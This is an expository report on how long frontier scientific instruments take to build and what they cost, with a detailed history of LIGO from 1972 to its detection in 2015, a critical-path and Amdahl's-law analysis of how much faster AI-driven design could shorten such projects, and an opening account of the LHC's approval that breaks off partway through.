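# Lead times and costs of frontier scientific instruments: LIGO, the Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope

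## What fills the years between an idea and a working instrument

The largest scientific instruments take decades to build. LIGO is a pair of American detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space-time that colliding black holes send out. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometer underground ring near Geneva where protons collide. The James Webb Space Telescope is an infrared observatory that NASA launched in 2021. All three are frontier instruments because each had to measure something that no existing instrument could, so it depended on technology that nobody had yet shown to work. An instrument's lead time is the time from the first workable concept to the first scientific result.

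Some of that time goes into design, meaning the thinking, calculating and simulating that need no hardware. Suppose an AI could do all of this far faster and better than the best human teams, without assuming anything about its control of factories or budgets. How much sooner would such instruments exist if design took no time at all?

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how long any particular technology would take to build. It proposes picking one technology, such as Dyson spheres or nanotechnology, fixing the assumptions about the AI, and estimating the time. Finished telescopes and colliders are less ambitious projects, but there are records of how long they took.

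### The phases

Agencies cut up the lead time in different ways and under different names. For a frontier instrument the work comes to roughly this:

- Concept: someone shows that a measurement is possible and sketches the machine that could make it. Physicists proposed a new electron–positron collider for the LHC's tunnel in 2012, and the idea has not got much further. Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of future collider options*, note that its main parameters still come from scaling earlier conceptual designs.
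- Design: engineers turn the sketch into specifications, simulations and drawings. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, spent the years from 2020 to 2025 on a feasibility study for the Future Circular Collider, a proposed ring of about 91 kilometers, and fixed where the tunnel would go.
- Technology development: teams build and test prototypes until a new component works. For the LHC's superconducting magnets this took 12 years and about $140 million, by the count of Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders*.
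- Approval and funding: governments decide whether to pay. When a project will cost more than $250 million over its life, NASA commits itself to a price and a date before Congress, and does so only once the preliminary design is complete.
- Fabrication: factories make the final parts, and contractors dig the tunnels and put up the buildings. The International Linear Collider, a proposed straight-line machine for electrons and positrons, would need between 1,000 and 6,000 refrigerated accelerator sections, each about 12 meters long, depending on its final energy.
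- Integration and test: crews assemble the finished parts and check that they work together. CERN has set aside a shutdown from 2026 to 2030 for installing the LHC's next big upgrade.
- Commissioning: operators bring the complete machine up to its intended performance. The LHC took six years to reach its design luminosity, which is the measure of how many collisions a collider can deliver. An earlier American machine, the SLC, had not got there after nine.

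Part of commissioning falls outside the lead time, since a collider can produce results well before it reaches full luminosity. Luminosity still rises slowly. Roser and colleagues describe the usual growth as exponential, L(t) = L(0)·exp(t/C), where C was between two and four years for the leading colliders of the past. Luminosity therefore grew about 2.7-fold every two to four years, in small steps, as operators learned to run the machine. Roser and colleagues expect C to be larger for future colliders, which will be more complex.

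The stages on this list overlap in practice. NASA's official life cycle puts concept work and technology development in one phase, preliminary design and the completion of technology in the next, and final design and fabrication in the one after that. Engineers also keep building test units during final design, so such a schedule doesn't show directly how many years design takes. NASA (1994) conceded that its life cycle was an idealization, because in a real project one subsystem may still be in development while another is already in test.

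### The critical path

Because phases overlap, the lead time is shorter than the sum of their lengths. For a version of the International Linear Collider with a collision energy of 1 TeV, Roser and colleagues allow 5 to 10 years for research and development, 3 to 5 for design and preparing industry, and 10 to 15 for construction. These add up to 18 to 30 years, but they estimate that first data would come after 13 to 18.

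Adding up a project's phases can also underestimate the time to first data. One proposal would collide electrons with protons from a future 91-kilometer ring. Its phases, which don't include any waiting time, total less than 13 years, but the same task force puts first data more than 25 years away, presumably because the proton ring has to be built first.

The critical path determines a project's finishing date. The US Government Accountability Office's *Ten Best Practices* defines it as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. A delay to any task on that path delays the whole project. Tasks off the path have float, meaning they can slip by some amount without delaying the finish.

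Suppose a hypothetical detector needs a new laser, which takes eight years to develop, and a building, which takes five. Work on both starts at the same time, and assembly takes another two years once both are ready. The detector takes ten years, and the building has three years of float. If the laser took four years instead of eight, the detector would be ready after seven years, only three years sooner, because the building would now be on the critical path. Shortening the laser's schedule further would not help unless the building were also finished faster. GAO's *Best Practice 6* tells auditors to look for this kind of shift, since tasks that are nearly critical are likely to become critical.

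The start date of a new instrument can depend on when people and money become available, rather than on engineering. According to Arduini and colleagues, no new large collider at CERN can realistically start before the mid-2040s, whatever its type and however ready its technology. The upgraded LHC will occupy the laboratory's people and money until the end of 2041, and moving them to a new machine will take more time, so even a perfect design delivered tomorrow would not bring the date forward.

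The wait is even longer for the proton collider that CERN would like to build in the 91-kilometer ring. It could start in the 2050s if CERN built it as a stand-alone project and only technology limited the schedule. Under the actual plan, an electron–positron collider uses the tunnel first, for about 15 years, and the proton collider starts in the mid-2070s. The order of the program and the resources behind it account for the difference of about two decades.

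### What faster design can save

Say that design takes up a share f of the schedule, and that something makes it k times faster while everything else stays the same. The fraction of the original time that remains is

(1 − f) + f/k

With f = 0.3 and k = 1,000, this gives 0.7 + 0.0003. About 70% of the time is left, and the project goes 1.43 times as fast. (The 0.3 is made up; the real shares have to come from the histories of the instruments.)

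A designer ten times faster than people would cut the remaining time to 73% of what it was. That is most of the possible gain, since even an infinitely fast designer would cut it only to 70%. If design takes a fraction f of the schedule, faster design can speed up the whole project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). Design would therefore have to fill at least 90% of the schedule for faster design alone to deliver an instrument ten times sooner.

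The fraction f is design's share of the critical path. It excludes years when designers were busy but the project was waiting for a parliament to decide or a tunnel to be finished. Even then, the formula gives the best case, because another chain of tasks may become the critical path when design is shortened, as the building did in the example above.

When several phases speed up by different amounts, each phase's time gets its own divisor:

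new time = t₁/k₁ + t₂/k₂ + t₃/k₃ + …

Suppose a 20-year project spends 6 years on design, 4 on technology development, 6 on fabrication and 4 on integration and test, one after another. If design were a thousand times faster, the project would still take about 14 years. If technology development and fabrication were also twice as fast, it would take about 9 years, and the 4 years of integration and test would be nearly half of the total.

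Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the gain from speeding up one part of a computation is limited by that part's share of the running time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in science. Jones counts telescopes, particle accelerators and gravitational-wave detectors among the research inputs that better AI does not replace, and suggests that even superintelligence may speed up progress only modestly in fields where experiment is a large share of the work, such as particle physics.

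Jones's numbers are higher than those from the formula above. If a third of the inputs become infinitely productive, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.5, while Jones gets 2.25 in a comparable case with bottlenecks of the same strength. Jones measures research progress per dollar and lets the budget shift, so money no longer needed for the tasks that AI has made nearly free goes to the remaining ones, which contributes a second factor of 1.5. An instrument project could likewise spend what it saved on designers on a second shift at the magnet factory, but that would change fabrication, which the simple formula treats as fixed.

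One of the calculation's two assumptions is that better design leaves the other phases as long as they were, which is doubtful. NASA's *Exploration Systems Engineering* teaches that early decisions constrain later activities, so a cleverer design might be quicker to make and test. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that more thought can sometimes replace a test altogether. But the other phases could also take longer if a designer who can calculate anything specifies parts that are very hard to manufacture.

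The other assumption is that design can be separated from the rest of the work. When a prototype fails, the designers have to revise the design according to how it failed. If much of the design time consists of such rounds, a faster designer will spend much of that time waiting for the next prototype.

### Counting the cost

Funding affects how quickly an instrument can be built. Roser and colleagues, for example, list limits on annual spending among the factors that shape how long accelerators take to build. Published costs are hard to compare because they seldom cover the same things.

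*Cost comparisons*, a table in CERN's staff bulletin, puts the LHC at 4.6 billion Swiss francs, then about $4 billion, and the Hubble Space Telescope at $1.5 billion, which makes the collider nearly three times as expensive. But the Hubble figure is the cost at launch. Undated slides from JINR, a physics institute near Moscow, put the telescope's lifetime cost at an estimated $6 billion, which would make it look more expensive than the collider. The slides are a weak source for the exact sum, but running an observatory for decades does add to the cost of building it, so a fair comparison needs either construction costs or lifetime costs for both instruments.

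Staff costs are also easy to miss, because budgets can list them separately from materials. For the machine that might follow the LHC, Arduini and colleagues do this, and put staff needs at 10,000 to 15,000 person-years, excluding contractors and commissioning. At $200,000 per person-year, the rate that Roser and colleagues use, that adds $2 billion to $3 billion. CERN's accounts for the LHC also list personnel separately, at 1,224 million francs for the machine and its experimental areas.

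American estimates usually include many costs that European ones leave out, such as management, research and development within the project, expected inflation, and a reserve for unforeseen problems. As a result, they can be up to twice as high for the same machine. One cost model that Roser and colleagues use multiplies the price of the hardware by 1.36 for labor, 1.10 for management, 1.075 for research before construction, 1.15 for inflation over about ten years of building, and 1.35 for reserve, which gives a total factor of 2.5. Under this model, a collider with $4 billion of hardware is a $10 billion project, and either figure could be reported in good faith as its cost.

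Cost estimates also depend on which year's prices they use. For its 2022 study, the task force raised the results of a 2014 cost model by 21% to bring them up to date, so the estimate for a $10 billion machine rose to $12.1 billion with no change in design.

*Assessing Risk in Costing High-energy Accelerators* (2012) explains why the cost of these machines is hard to estimate. Tunnels, buildings and services make up much of the budget and usually have market prices. The high-technology components that make the machine a frontier instrument often have none, because the project is their only customer, so their estimates are the least certain. Even when factories already make a part, its price varies with the size of the production run. The refrigerated accelerator sections cost about $4 million each in a run of 50 and $2 million in a run of 100, and the task force projects $1 million each for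 6,000.

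## LIGO: forty-three years from concept to detection

LIGO's lead time runs from 1972, when Rainer Weiss of MIT wrote up the first workable concept, to September 14, 2015, when the detectors picked up their first gravitational wave. As late as April 1992, the *Science* article *LIGO* projected that construction would start that year and the search for waves would start in 1998.

### What LIGO measures

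A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it at right angles to that, and then the reverse. An object twice as long changes by twice as much, so physicists give the strength of a wave as a strain, the change in length divided by the length:

h = ΔL / L

The first waves that LIGO detected had a peak strain of about 10⁻²¹. LIGO's arms are 4 kilometers long, so a wave of that strength changes their length by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ meters, a few hundred times smaller than the width of a proton.

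To detect such a change, LIGO splits a laser beam in two and sends the halves down two arms at right angles. Mirrors at the far ends reflect the light back to where the beam was split, and the halves recombine. Operators adjust the arms so that the returning beams cancel and a light sensor at the exit stays dark. When a wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the beams no longer cancel exactly and some light reaches the sensor. This arrangement is called a Michelson interferometer. LIGO's mirrors hang as pendulums so that they are free to move with the wave. LIGO has observatories in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. A gravitational wave reaches both within 10 milliseconds, so scientists can rule out disturbances that affect only one site, such as vibrations from a passing truck.

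*Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I* (Weiss, 2017) describes two difficulties in measuring a displacement of 10⁻¹⁸ meters. The laser light has a wavelength of about 10⁻⁶ meters, so the instrument must detect a change of a millionth of a millionth of a wavelength. The ground also shakes by about 10⁻⁶ meters even in quiet places, so the mirrors must be shielded from this motion by a factor of 10¹². *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (Chen, Nester and Ni, 2016) estimates that when Einstein predicted the waves in 1916, the strain gauges of the day fell short of the sensitivity needed to detect them by 16 orders of magnitude.

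### What the 1972 report settled

In the late 1960s, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland was reporting that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminum bars, and students in Weiss's course on general relativity asked about his results. Weiss spent a weekend on a simpler scheme, timing a beam of light between two free masses. Two Soviet physicists, Gertsenshtein and Pustovoit, had published a similar idea in the early 1960s, but Weiss did not know of it. When other groups failed to confirm Weber's results, Weiss returned to the scheme to find out whether it could be built. According to *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2018), he sat in a little room and thought of every conceivable source of noise. That analysis is why LIGO's lead time is counted from 1972 rather than from the earlier proposals.

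Weiss (1972), in *Electromagnetically Coupled Broadband Gravitational Antenna*, estimated nine kinds of noise for a sample instrument. Each estimate is a power spectrum, Δx²/Δf, meaning the squared displacement that the noise would imitate per unit of frequency. The most stubborn kind comes from the light itself, because photons arrive at random:

Δx²/Δf ≥ hcλ / (8π² ε P b² e^(−b(1−R)))

Here h is Planck's constant (not the strain), c the speed of light, λ the laser's wavelength, ε the efficiency of the light sensor and P the laser's power. The light passes along each arm b times between mirrors that reflect a fraction R of it. More passes make the signal larger, but each reflection loses some light. The best number of passes is b = 2/(1 − R), or 400 for mirrors that reflect 99.5% of the light. With a half-watt laser the noise is then about 10⁻³³ cm²/Hz, and Weiss could compare the other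 noise sources with that figure.

| Source of noise | Estimate (cm²/Hz, with f in Hz, unless stated) | Weiss's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random arrival of photons | 10⁻³³ | Best number of passes; reading the signal at a frequency where the laser is quiet |
| Unsteady laser frequency | up to 10⁻³⁴ | Arms of nearly equal length |
| Heat shaking the suspended mirrors | 10⁻²⁴/f⁴ | Materials and suspensions that lose very little energy |
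| Pressure of the laser light | a millionth of the thermal force noise | Symmetrical arms and a steady laser |
| Ground motion | at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁸/f⁸ | Suspended mirrors, possibly several suspensions in series |
| Leftover gas near warm mirrors | 10⁻¹⁵/f of the thermal force noise | A good vacuum |
| Cosmic rays | 10⁻⁴⁰/f⁴ | Mirrors deep underground, if necessary |
| Shifting gravity of nearby ground and air | far below the ground motion that passes the suspension | None needed at that level |
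| Electric and magnetic fields | 10⁻³⁸/f⁴ and 10⁻³⁶/f⁴ | Shielding |

In this sample instrument, most of the noise comes from photons above roughly 200 Hz and from heat and ground motion below that. By the same calculation, one-meter arms would have been enough to check Weber's pulses, with a signal about 100 times the noise. Detecting the strongest waves that the pulsar in the Crab Nebula could plausibly emit would require kilometer-long arms and about a day of averaging.

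By 1972 Weiss had described the instrument's layout, its scale and most of the obstacles. The largest gap was the suspension, for which he wrote that there was "no obvious optimal design", although the instrument's success depended heavily on it. A real pendulum swings, twists and bounces at once, and noise in one of these motions leaks into the others. Weiss suggested hanging several suspensions in series, because their isolation multiplies, but warned that more moving parts would make this problem worse.

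Some of the data Weiss needed did not exist. Nobody had measured the ground's motion above 100 Hz at the quiet site he used for reference, and there were no data on rapid fluctuations in local gravity. He could not have filled these gaps by working on the problem for longer, because they required new measurements.

The 1972 report's list was also incomplete. Weiss said in his Nobel lecture that a German group built a 3-meter prototype and soon found the noise processes that would limit it, including some that he "had neglected". One of the group's inventions dealt with stray light scattering inside the instrument, which is not among the nine noise sources on the list. In a short history of the project, Thorne and Weiss nevertheless credit the report with identifying all the fundamental noise sources.

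### Prototypes, 1971 to 1986

By the time the report came out, Owens and Weiss had already announced in *Gravitation Research* that work on a prototype was under way at MIT. Military research funds paid for the prototype, which had arms 1.5 meters long. That support ended in 1974. Opponents of the Vietnam War and some of its supporters wanted the military to fund only research essential to its mission, and the laboratory's director judged that gravitation did not qualify. Weiss spent the next several years applying to other agencies, whose reviewers doubted that interferometers would work and had soured on gravitational waves after Weber.

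The European groups kept working on prototypes. After its 3-meter prototype, the German group built a 30-meter one to test whether the noise scaled with length as theory predicted. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow replaced Weiss's many separate bounces with an optical cavity, in which light builds up between two facing mirrors, because separate bounces suffered more from scattered light. Both groups also came up with power recycling. When the returning beams cancel at the exit, nearly all of the light heads back toward the laser, and an extra mirror there can send it in again. This raises the power in the instrument several hundredfold without a more powerful laser. These design ideas came from people working daily to reduce a prototype's noise, so it's hard to say how many of them a designer without a prototype would have had, or how soon.

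In 1979 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which still funds LIGO, began to fund work at Caltech and MIT. Caltech had recruited Drever, who built a 40-meter prototype with Stan Whitcomb. MIT finished its 1.5-meter instrument and led a study of what a full-size detector would require, with help from one engineering firm on the vacuum system and another on sites and construction. *A Study of a Long Baseline Gravitational Wave Antenna System* (Linsay, Saulson and colleagues, 1983) concluded that building at least two long detectors was feasible, and worked out how costs would change with the design.

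After encouragement from an NSF committee, Caltech and MIT founded LIGO as a joint project in 1984. MIT (1984) told the NSF that prototypes were advanced enough that the next step was to apply their techniques over long baselines. Groundbreaking took place ten years later.

Drever, Weiss and the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne ran the project as equals, which was part of the trouble. Drever and Weiss disagreed about technical choices, and *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) attributes many of the delays of 1984 and 1985 to their arguments, which Thorne mediated when possible. A summary of Weiss's oral history at Caltech calls the arrangement unworkable. The project sent the NSF a proposal for its final design study in September 1985, but the proposal was still on hold more than a year later. In LIGO's *Scientific Case for and Overview of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational Wave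 Observatory* (1986), written for an outside review that November, the project promised to resubmit the proposal if the reviewers were favorable.

The reviewers met for a week. In their January 1987 report, they encouraged the NSF to build two full-size detectors at widely separated sites, but insisted that LIGO first find a single director.

### Congress and the management crisis

Rochus Vogt of Caltech took the job in 1987. Buderi's *Going After Gravity* reports that the NSF raised its support to $10.6 million over 30 months and that its officials hoped the 1990 budget would bring another $100 million for construction, but it did not. Vogt's team took until December 1989 to finish a construction proposal detailed enough to support a schedule and a price. The team asked for two sites with 4-kilometer arms. Each would first house a detector built from technology that was nearly ready, and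 later a much more sensitive one. The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, approved the proposal in May 1990.

Congress refused the request and gave the NSF $500,000 for research. According to reports from the time recounted in AIP's *LIGO* (1999), one member of a House subcommittee asked the NSF's director what the great loss would be if nobody built LIGO. In 1991 some scientists also opposed the project. Tony Tyson, an astrophysicist at Bell Labs, testified that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to measure the waves it was designed to find, and that the money, by then a total of $211 million, would do more good in small projects, The Scientist reported. He was right about the first detectors, but the second generation did detect waves. House appropriators again offered only $500,000, but this time the Senate backed the full request, and in September LIGO got its first $23.5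 million.

The NSF received 19 site proposals from 17 states and chose Hanford and Livingston in February 1992. Inside Science's *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (2016) argues that the choice saved the project, because members of Congress from those two states now had jobs to defend.

The project's management then broke down again. A summary of Barry Barish's oral history at Caltech describes the technical and project reviews of 1992 and 1993 as disastrous, but the chronology by LIGO (2010) records that an NSF panel endorsed the project's technical status in the summer of 1993. The NSF evidently still doubted Caltech's management, because it withheld $35 million of the funding for the fiscal year that began that October. In July 1994 a Senate committee said that LIGO could also spend none of the next fiscal year's $50 million budget until the National Science Board approved a new management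 plan. Some engineering continued during the freeze, including design of the vacuum system and the beam tubes.

Barish, a particle physicist, took over LIGO in February 1994. Congress had just canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas on which he had been leading a detector team. The cancellation left experienced managers and engineers looking for work, and LIGO hired several. In *Success in scientific management* (CERN Courier, 2020), Barish said the first problem was to make LIGO smaller by moving out people who could not contribute constructively in the long run.

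The design also needed updating. By Barish's account, it had hardly changed between 1989 and 1994. It still called for an argon-ion laser, although solid-state lasers had become the better choice, and for analog electronics where digital controls would work.

Barish's team also rebaselined the project, replacing its official cost and finishing date with new ones. The board approved this in November 1994, adding $84.7 million to the $212 million already agreed for construction and research. AIP's *Good News for NSF's Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994) breaks the increase down. The largest part, $36.6 million, or more than 40%, came from extending construction from four years to seven. Another $23.1 million went mostly to more sophisticated detectors, $16 million to additional staff and $9 million to extra reserve.

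Some of the decade between 1984 and 1994 was useful because the detector technology was still being developed. It was 1991 before Caltech's 40-meter prototype reached the displacement sensitivity that LIGO needed. An MIT prototype did not demonstrate that it could measure the light precisely enough until July 1997, when construction was well under way. If Congress had funded LIGO in 1986, the buildings would probably have been finished sooner, but the project might then have had to wait for good enough detectors.

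### Construction, 1994 to 1999

Crews broke ground at Hanford in July 1994 and at Livingston a year later. Work then went much as Barish's team had planned. At Hanford, contractors began installing the long vacuum tubes in October 1996, and LIGO accepted the last of them in February 1998. Mirror production took place over the same period. Raw glass arrived in December 1996, the first polished pieces in June 1997 and the first completed mirrors in May 1998. LIGO had its first fully measured mirror at Hanford in December 1998, two years after the glass arrived. Each section of tube also needed baking to drive out water and other chemicals that would disturb the laser beam, which took until June 2000 at Livingston.

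LIGO was inaugurated in November 1999. Rita Colwell, the NSF's director, called the project "on-time and on-budget", which was true of the 1994 plan. But the first search was going to be four years later than projected in the 1992 *Science* article, and construction had cost about $85 million more than the sum first agreed.

### Why commissioning took six more years

At the inauguration, LIGO's buildings and vacuum tubes were in place, but its detectors were only partly installed. The next milestone was lock, which the detectors need to take measurements. In this state, control systems hold all the mirrors so steadily that light builds up in the cavities and the beams cancel at the exit. LIGO first achieved lock in October 2000, on a 2-kilometer detector that shared the vacuum system at Hanford with the 4-kilometer one.

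At that point the detectors were far too noisy. According to *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021), the following years of commissioning involved making the subsystems work together, automating the steps that bring a detector into lock, and above all tracking down noise. *Detector Description and Performance for the First Coincidence Observations* describes how operators would tune individual subsystems for a while and then run the complete detector to see how it behaved. From 2002 they also paused this work to search for gravitational waves. Barish (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, II*, explains that some improvements between searches were planned, while others came from what the team had learned in the previous search. A louder noise source can mask a quieter one, so it is hard to track them all down at once.

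Ground motion also caused trouble at the sites. In February 2001, four months after first lock, an earthquake in Washington State disrupted commissioning. At Livingston, the problem was everyday ground motion. Between March and June 2004, engineers installed a system there that actively counteracts this motion, whereas the original equipment had relied on passive damping. Only Livingston got the new system at that point, which suggests that passive isolation was good enough at Hanford. The system was part of the next generation of LIGO and was installed several years early.

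All three detectors ran together for the first scientific search in August 2002, the date the NSF had forecast in 1999, but they were still well short of their intended performance. By Thorne and Weiss's figures, the lowest strain noise fell from 10⁻¹⁹ in 2002 to 1.5 × 10⁻²² at design sensitivity, a more than 600-fold improvement.

LIGO's own histories give different dates for when it reached design sensitivity. LIGO's 2010 chronology gives November 2005, a later one gives March 2005, LIGO's *Timeline* gives 2006, and Thorne and Weiss give 2010. The dates may be based on different tests. A long search at full sensitivity began in November 2005 and ran through all of 2006 and most of 2007, and the last search with the improved original detectors ended in 2010. By either 2005 date, commissioning took about five years from first lock and not quite six from the inauguration.

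The search that began in 2005 had collected a full year of data by October 2007. Neither that search nor the next one detected gravitational waves.

### Advanced LIGO

Two ideas used in LIGO's second-generation detectors date from the 1980s. Multiple pendulums for the mirrors became part of the concept in 1984, before LIGO had a single director. Signal recycling followed in 1988. In this technique, an additional mirror at the detector's exit sends the signal back in, which lets operators tune the frequencies to which the detector is most sensitive.

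Laboratory demonstrations came much later. In 1998 physicists at JILA, a research institute in Colorado, demonstrated a platform that senses ground motion and cancels it. The fused-silica suspension was demonstrated in 2000. It hangs each mirror from glass fibers, which lose less energy than steel wire and so shake less with heat. A laser of the required power was demonstrated in 2005, after LIGO had proposed the upgrade to the NSF in 2003 and the National Science Board had approved it in October 2004.

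The project did not formally start until April 2008. The administration had listed it in the 2005 budget for a start that year, and the NSF reviewed its cost and schedule in 2006. Not all of those three and a half years were spent waiting for money, since they included the laser demonstration and a trial in the original detectors of a system that corrects for mirrors warping as the laser heats them. But the ideas had been around for two decades, and the final delay was at least partly due to the budget.

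LIGO began making parts in 2008. It shut down the old detectors in October 2010 and refitted both observatories inside the existing vacuum system, which Vogt's proposal had deliberately made large enough for a second generation. The main changes were these:

- Each mirror now hangs from four pendulums in a chain instead of one. A single stage weakens ground motion in proportion to 1/f², so four stages give 1/f⁸ at high frequencies.
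- The mirrors weigh 40 kilograms instead of 11, which makes them harder for the laser light to push around.
- Active platforms under the suspensions cut motion at low frequencies by a further factor of about 100.
- The laser can deliver 180 watts instead of 18, although at the time of the first detection LIGO was using only a little more power than before, because of heating, scattered light and instability.

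Weiss suggested the chain of pendulums in 1972, but it took almost four decades for the hardware to reach an observatory. He had objected at the time that every extra stage adds motions that couple with each other, and the suspension builders in Glasgow and elsewhere had to overcome this problem.

Installation at Livingston ended in April 2014. The detector held lock for two hours in May, and in July it was more sensitive than the original had ever been. Hanford was about nine months behind. On September 14, 2015, shortly before the first official search, both detectors recorded the merger of two black holes, each about 30 times as massive as the sun. Their noise was still about three times the level planned for the upgrade.

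The machine took much longer to reach full performance. One goal from the start had been to detect merging neutron stars at 150 megaparsecs, ten times as far away as the original detectors could. LIGO's *Our Evolving Detectors* gives 2023 as the year the machine reached that range, eight years after the first detection.

### Could LIGO have skipped the first generation?

Thorne and Weiss write that the leap from the prototypes to the advanced detectors was too great for a single step, and that taking two steps was essential to LIGO's success. The American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (2016) gives the same reason in almost the same words, so it is hardly separate evidence. Thorne and Weiss also helped write the proposal for the two-step plan, so they are defending their own decision.

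The evidence from the 1990s supports the claim well. When Vogt's team wrote the proposal in 1989, nobody had demonstrated the active platforms, the glass suspensions or the laser. Barish called even the supposedly safe first generation "hardly conservative". It was 100 times larger than the prototypes and had to perform at least 100 times better. It then needed five years of commissioning, even though its technology had already worked in the laboratory.

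Another single-step approach is harder to rule out. LIGO could have put up the buildings and the vacuum system, then waited for the advanced technology before installing any detectors. The first generation's searches turned out to add almost nothing to the chance of finding gravitational waves. The number of mergers within reach grows with the cube of the range, and by the end of their first search the advanced detectors could detect neutron-star mergers out to 80 megaparsecs. That volume is about 150 times what the first generation covered, so a week of observing was equivalent to nearly three years with the original detectors.

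The first generation did give the staff practice. Livingston's new detector passed the old one's best sensitivity about two months after its first two-hour lock, whereas the original machines had needed about five years from first lock to reach their design sensitivity. Better parts explain some of the difference, but the staff had also spent a decade learning what goes wrong in a 4-kilometer interferometer, and they had tested some of the new parts in the old machine. Barish regards keeping those people together as crucial to the detection. A team starting without that experience in 2010 would have met the same problems later, with a more complicated detector, and probably would not have found anything by 2015.

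KAGRA, a Japanese detector deep underground with cooled mirrors, is a loose comparison. Its design relies on more new technology than LIGO's did, and in 2020 it joined the end of LIGO's third search at very modest sensitivity. That fits the idea that large technical advances take a long time, though KAGRA's site, budget and history also differ from LIGO's.

Even if LIGO needed two generations of detectors, they need not have been so far apart. Serious work on the second generation got its own funded program only around 2000, after the first was built. Barish had asked the NSF for that order so that the same key people could do both. With more people and money, some of the demonstrations of 1998 to 2005 might have come while the observatories were being built. LIGO planned two generations because the technology it needed was missing, but the length of the gap also depended on how many experts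 it could employ at once.

### What it cost

Construction and associated research for the first LIGO cost just under $300 million, up from the $212 million originally agreed. The upgrade cost the NSF $205 million, according to NSF's *Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO)*, and British, German and Australian partners contributed equipment and services worth about $40 million more. The NSF therefore spent about $500 million on the original LIGO and its upgrade, not adjusted for inflation.

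Totals for the whole project are much larger. Inside Science put the figure at around $1.1 billion in February 2016. LIGO's *NSF and the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory*, a fact sheet from about 2022, gives $1.4 billion for the NSF's investment up to then, including operations and research grants as well as construction and upgrades. Construction and upgrades account for only a little over a third of that sum. Running the observatories cost $45 million in 2023 alone. Some of the operating money paid for commissioning, which was part of finishing the instrument. The 1994 budget set aside $68.7 million for commissioning and operations up to 2001, separately from construction.

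### The next detectors

LIGO completed its fourth search in November 2025. Its current upgrade, A+, should make it about two and a half times as sensitive as Advanced LIGO during a fifth search. The NSF's budget request for 2025 tentatively scheduled that search for 2027 to 2029.

LIGO-India comes closest to testing how fast a detector can be built when the design is finished and many of the parts already exist. LIGO made a third set of advanced components, worth about $80 million, for a second detector at Hanford, but set them aside for India. The United States and India signed an agreement in March 2016. India's government approved construction in 2023, in April according to LIGO's news page and in June according to the NSF. A fact sheet from about 2022 said the detector might be running in the late 2020s.

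That now looks optimistic. *Atomic Energy Director Reviews LIGO India Project In Hingoli* (Gajbhiye, 2026) reported in July 2026 that officials were discussing limits on quarrying, blasting, railways and wind turbines within as much as 60 kilometers of what the article still called the proposed site. Hanford took a little over six years from groundbreaking to first lock. At that pace, if work started in 2026, LIGO-India would reach first lock in about 2032, some 16 years after the agreement, and would still need commissioning.

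The detectors after that need new and much larger sites. Cosmic Explorer would have arms 40 kilometers long, ten times the length of LIGO's. The Einstein Telescope would be a triangle with 10-kilometer sides, built deep underground, where the ground vibrates less. LIGO describes both as still being explored and gives no starting date for either.

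## The Large Hadron Collider: winning approval and money, 1984 to 2002

The LHC sends two beams of protons around its ring in opposite directions and collides them inside four large detectors. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, so higher-energy collisions can produce heavier ones. CERN designed the machine for 14 TeV per collision, with 7 TeV from each beam, about 7,000 times the energy contained in a proton's mass. Its main target was the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by the standard theory's explanation of why other particles have mass. CERN planned to put the LHC in the tunnel it was building for the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which ran from 1989 to 2000. Reusing the tunnel saved the cost of a new one and let CERN feed the ring from its older accelerators. It also fixed the size of the ring, so higher energy required stronger magnets, which CERN could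 not install until LEP had finished.

### Room for a second machine

The LHC's lead time begins in March 1984, when particle physicists and accelerator builders met in Lausanne to discuss the idea. *The Large Hadron Collider* (Evans, 2011) gives this meeting as the generally accepted start of the project. Evans, who led the project from 1994, recalled in CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008) that he and others had been working on designs since 1981. According to CERN Courier, a paper by Steve Myers and Wolfgang Schnell was the first to bring the ideas together, and it already called for magnets with two beam pipes.

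The width of the LEP tunnel was a political question. In *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), Luciano Maiani, who ran CERN from 1999 to 2003, recalls that Britain and other northern countries wanted the tunnel as narrow as possible to avoid endangering LEP's approval. Others wanted space for a later proton machine. The compromise left room for one ring of superconducting magnets, which seemed odd, because a proton collider needs two, since protons traveling in opposite directions need opposite magnetic fields to keep them in the ring. Maiani dates the birth of the LHC to 1985, when Giorgio Brianti of CERN presented a design that put both beam pipes, with their opposite fields, inside a single magnet.

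### The Superconducting Super Collider

In the summer of 1983, American physicists proposed a much larger proton collider, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). It was to reach 40 TeV, almost three times the LHC's energy, in a new ring about 87 kilometers around. The government later chose a site for it in Texas. Chris Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN from 1994 to 1998, told Riordan that CERN did no serious work on its own proton collider until the American proposal appeared (*Christopher Llewellyn Smith*, 2010). Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had chosen 40 TeV because no machine in the LEP tunnel could match it.

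Since CERN could not compete on energy, Carlo Rubbia, its head from 1989 to 1993, argued for more collisions. Protons are made of quarks and gluons, and the pair of these particles that collides usually carries only a small part of the protons' energy. As a rule of thumb, Maiani says, a collider can find new particles up to about a quarter of its beam energy, which is 5 TeV for the SSC and a little under 2 TeV for the LHC. With 100 times the luminosity, the rare collisions between unusually energetic quarks or gluons would happen often enough to study, raising the LHC's reach to between 2.5 and 3 TeV.

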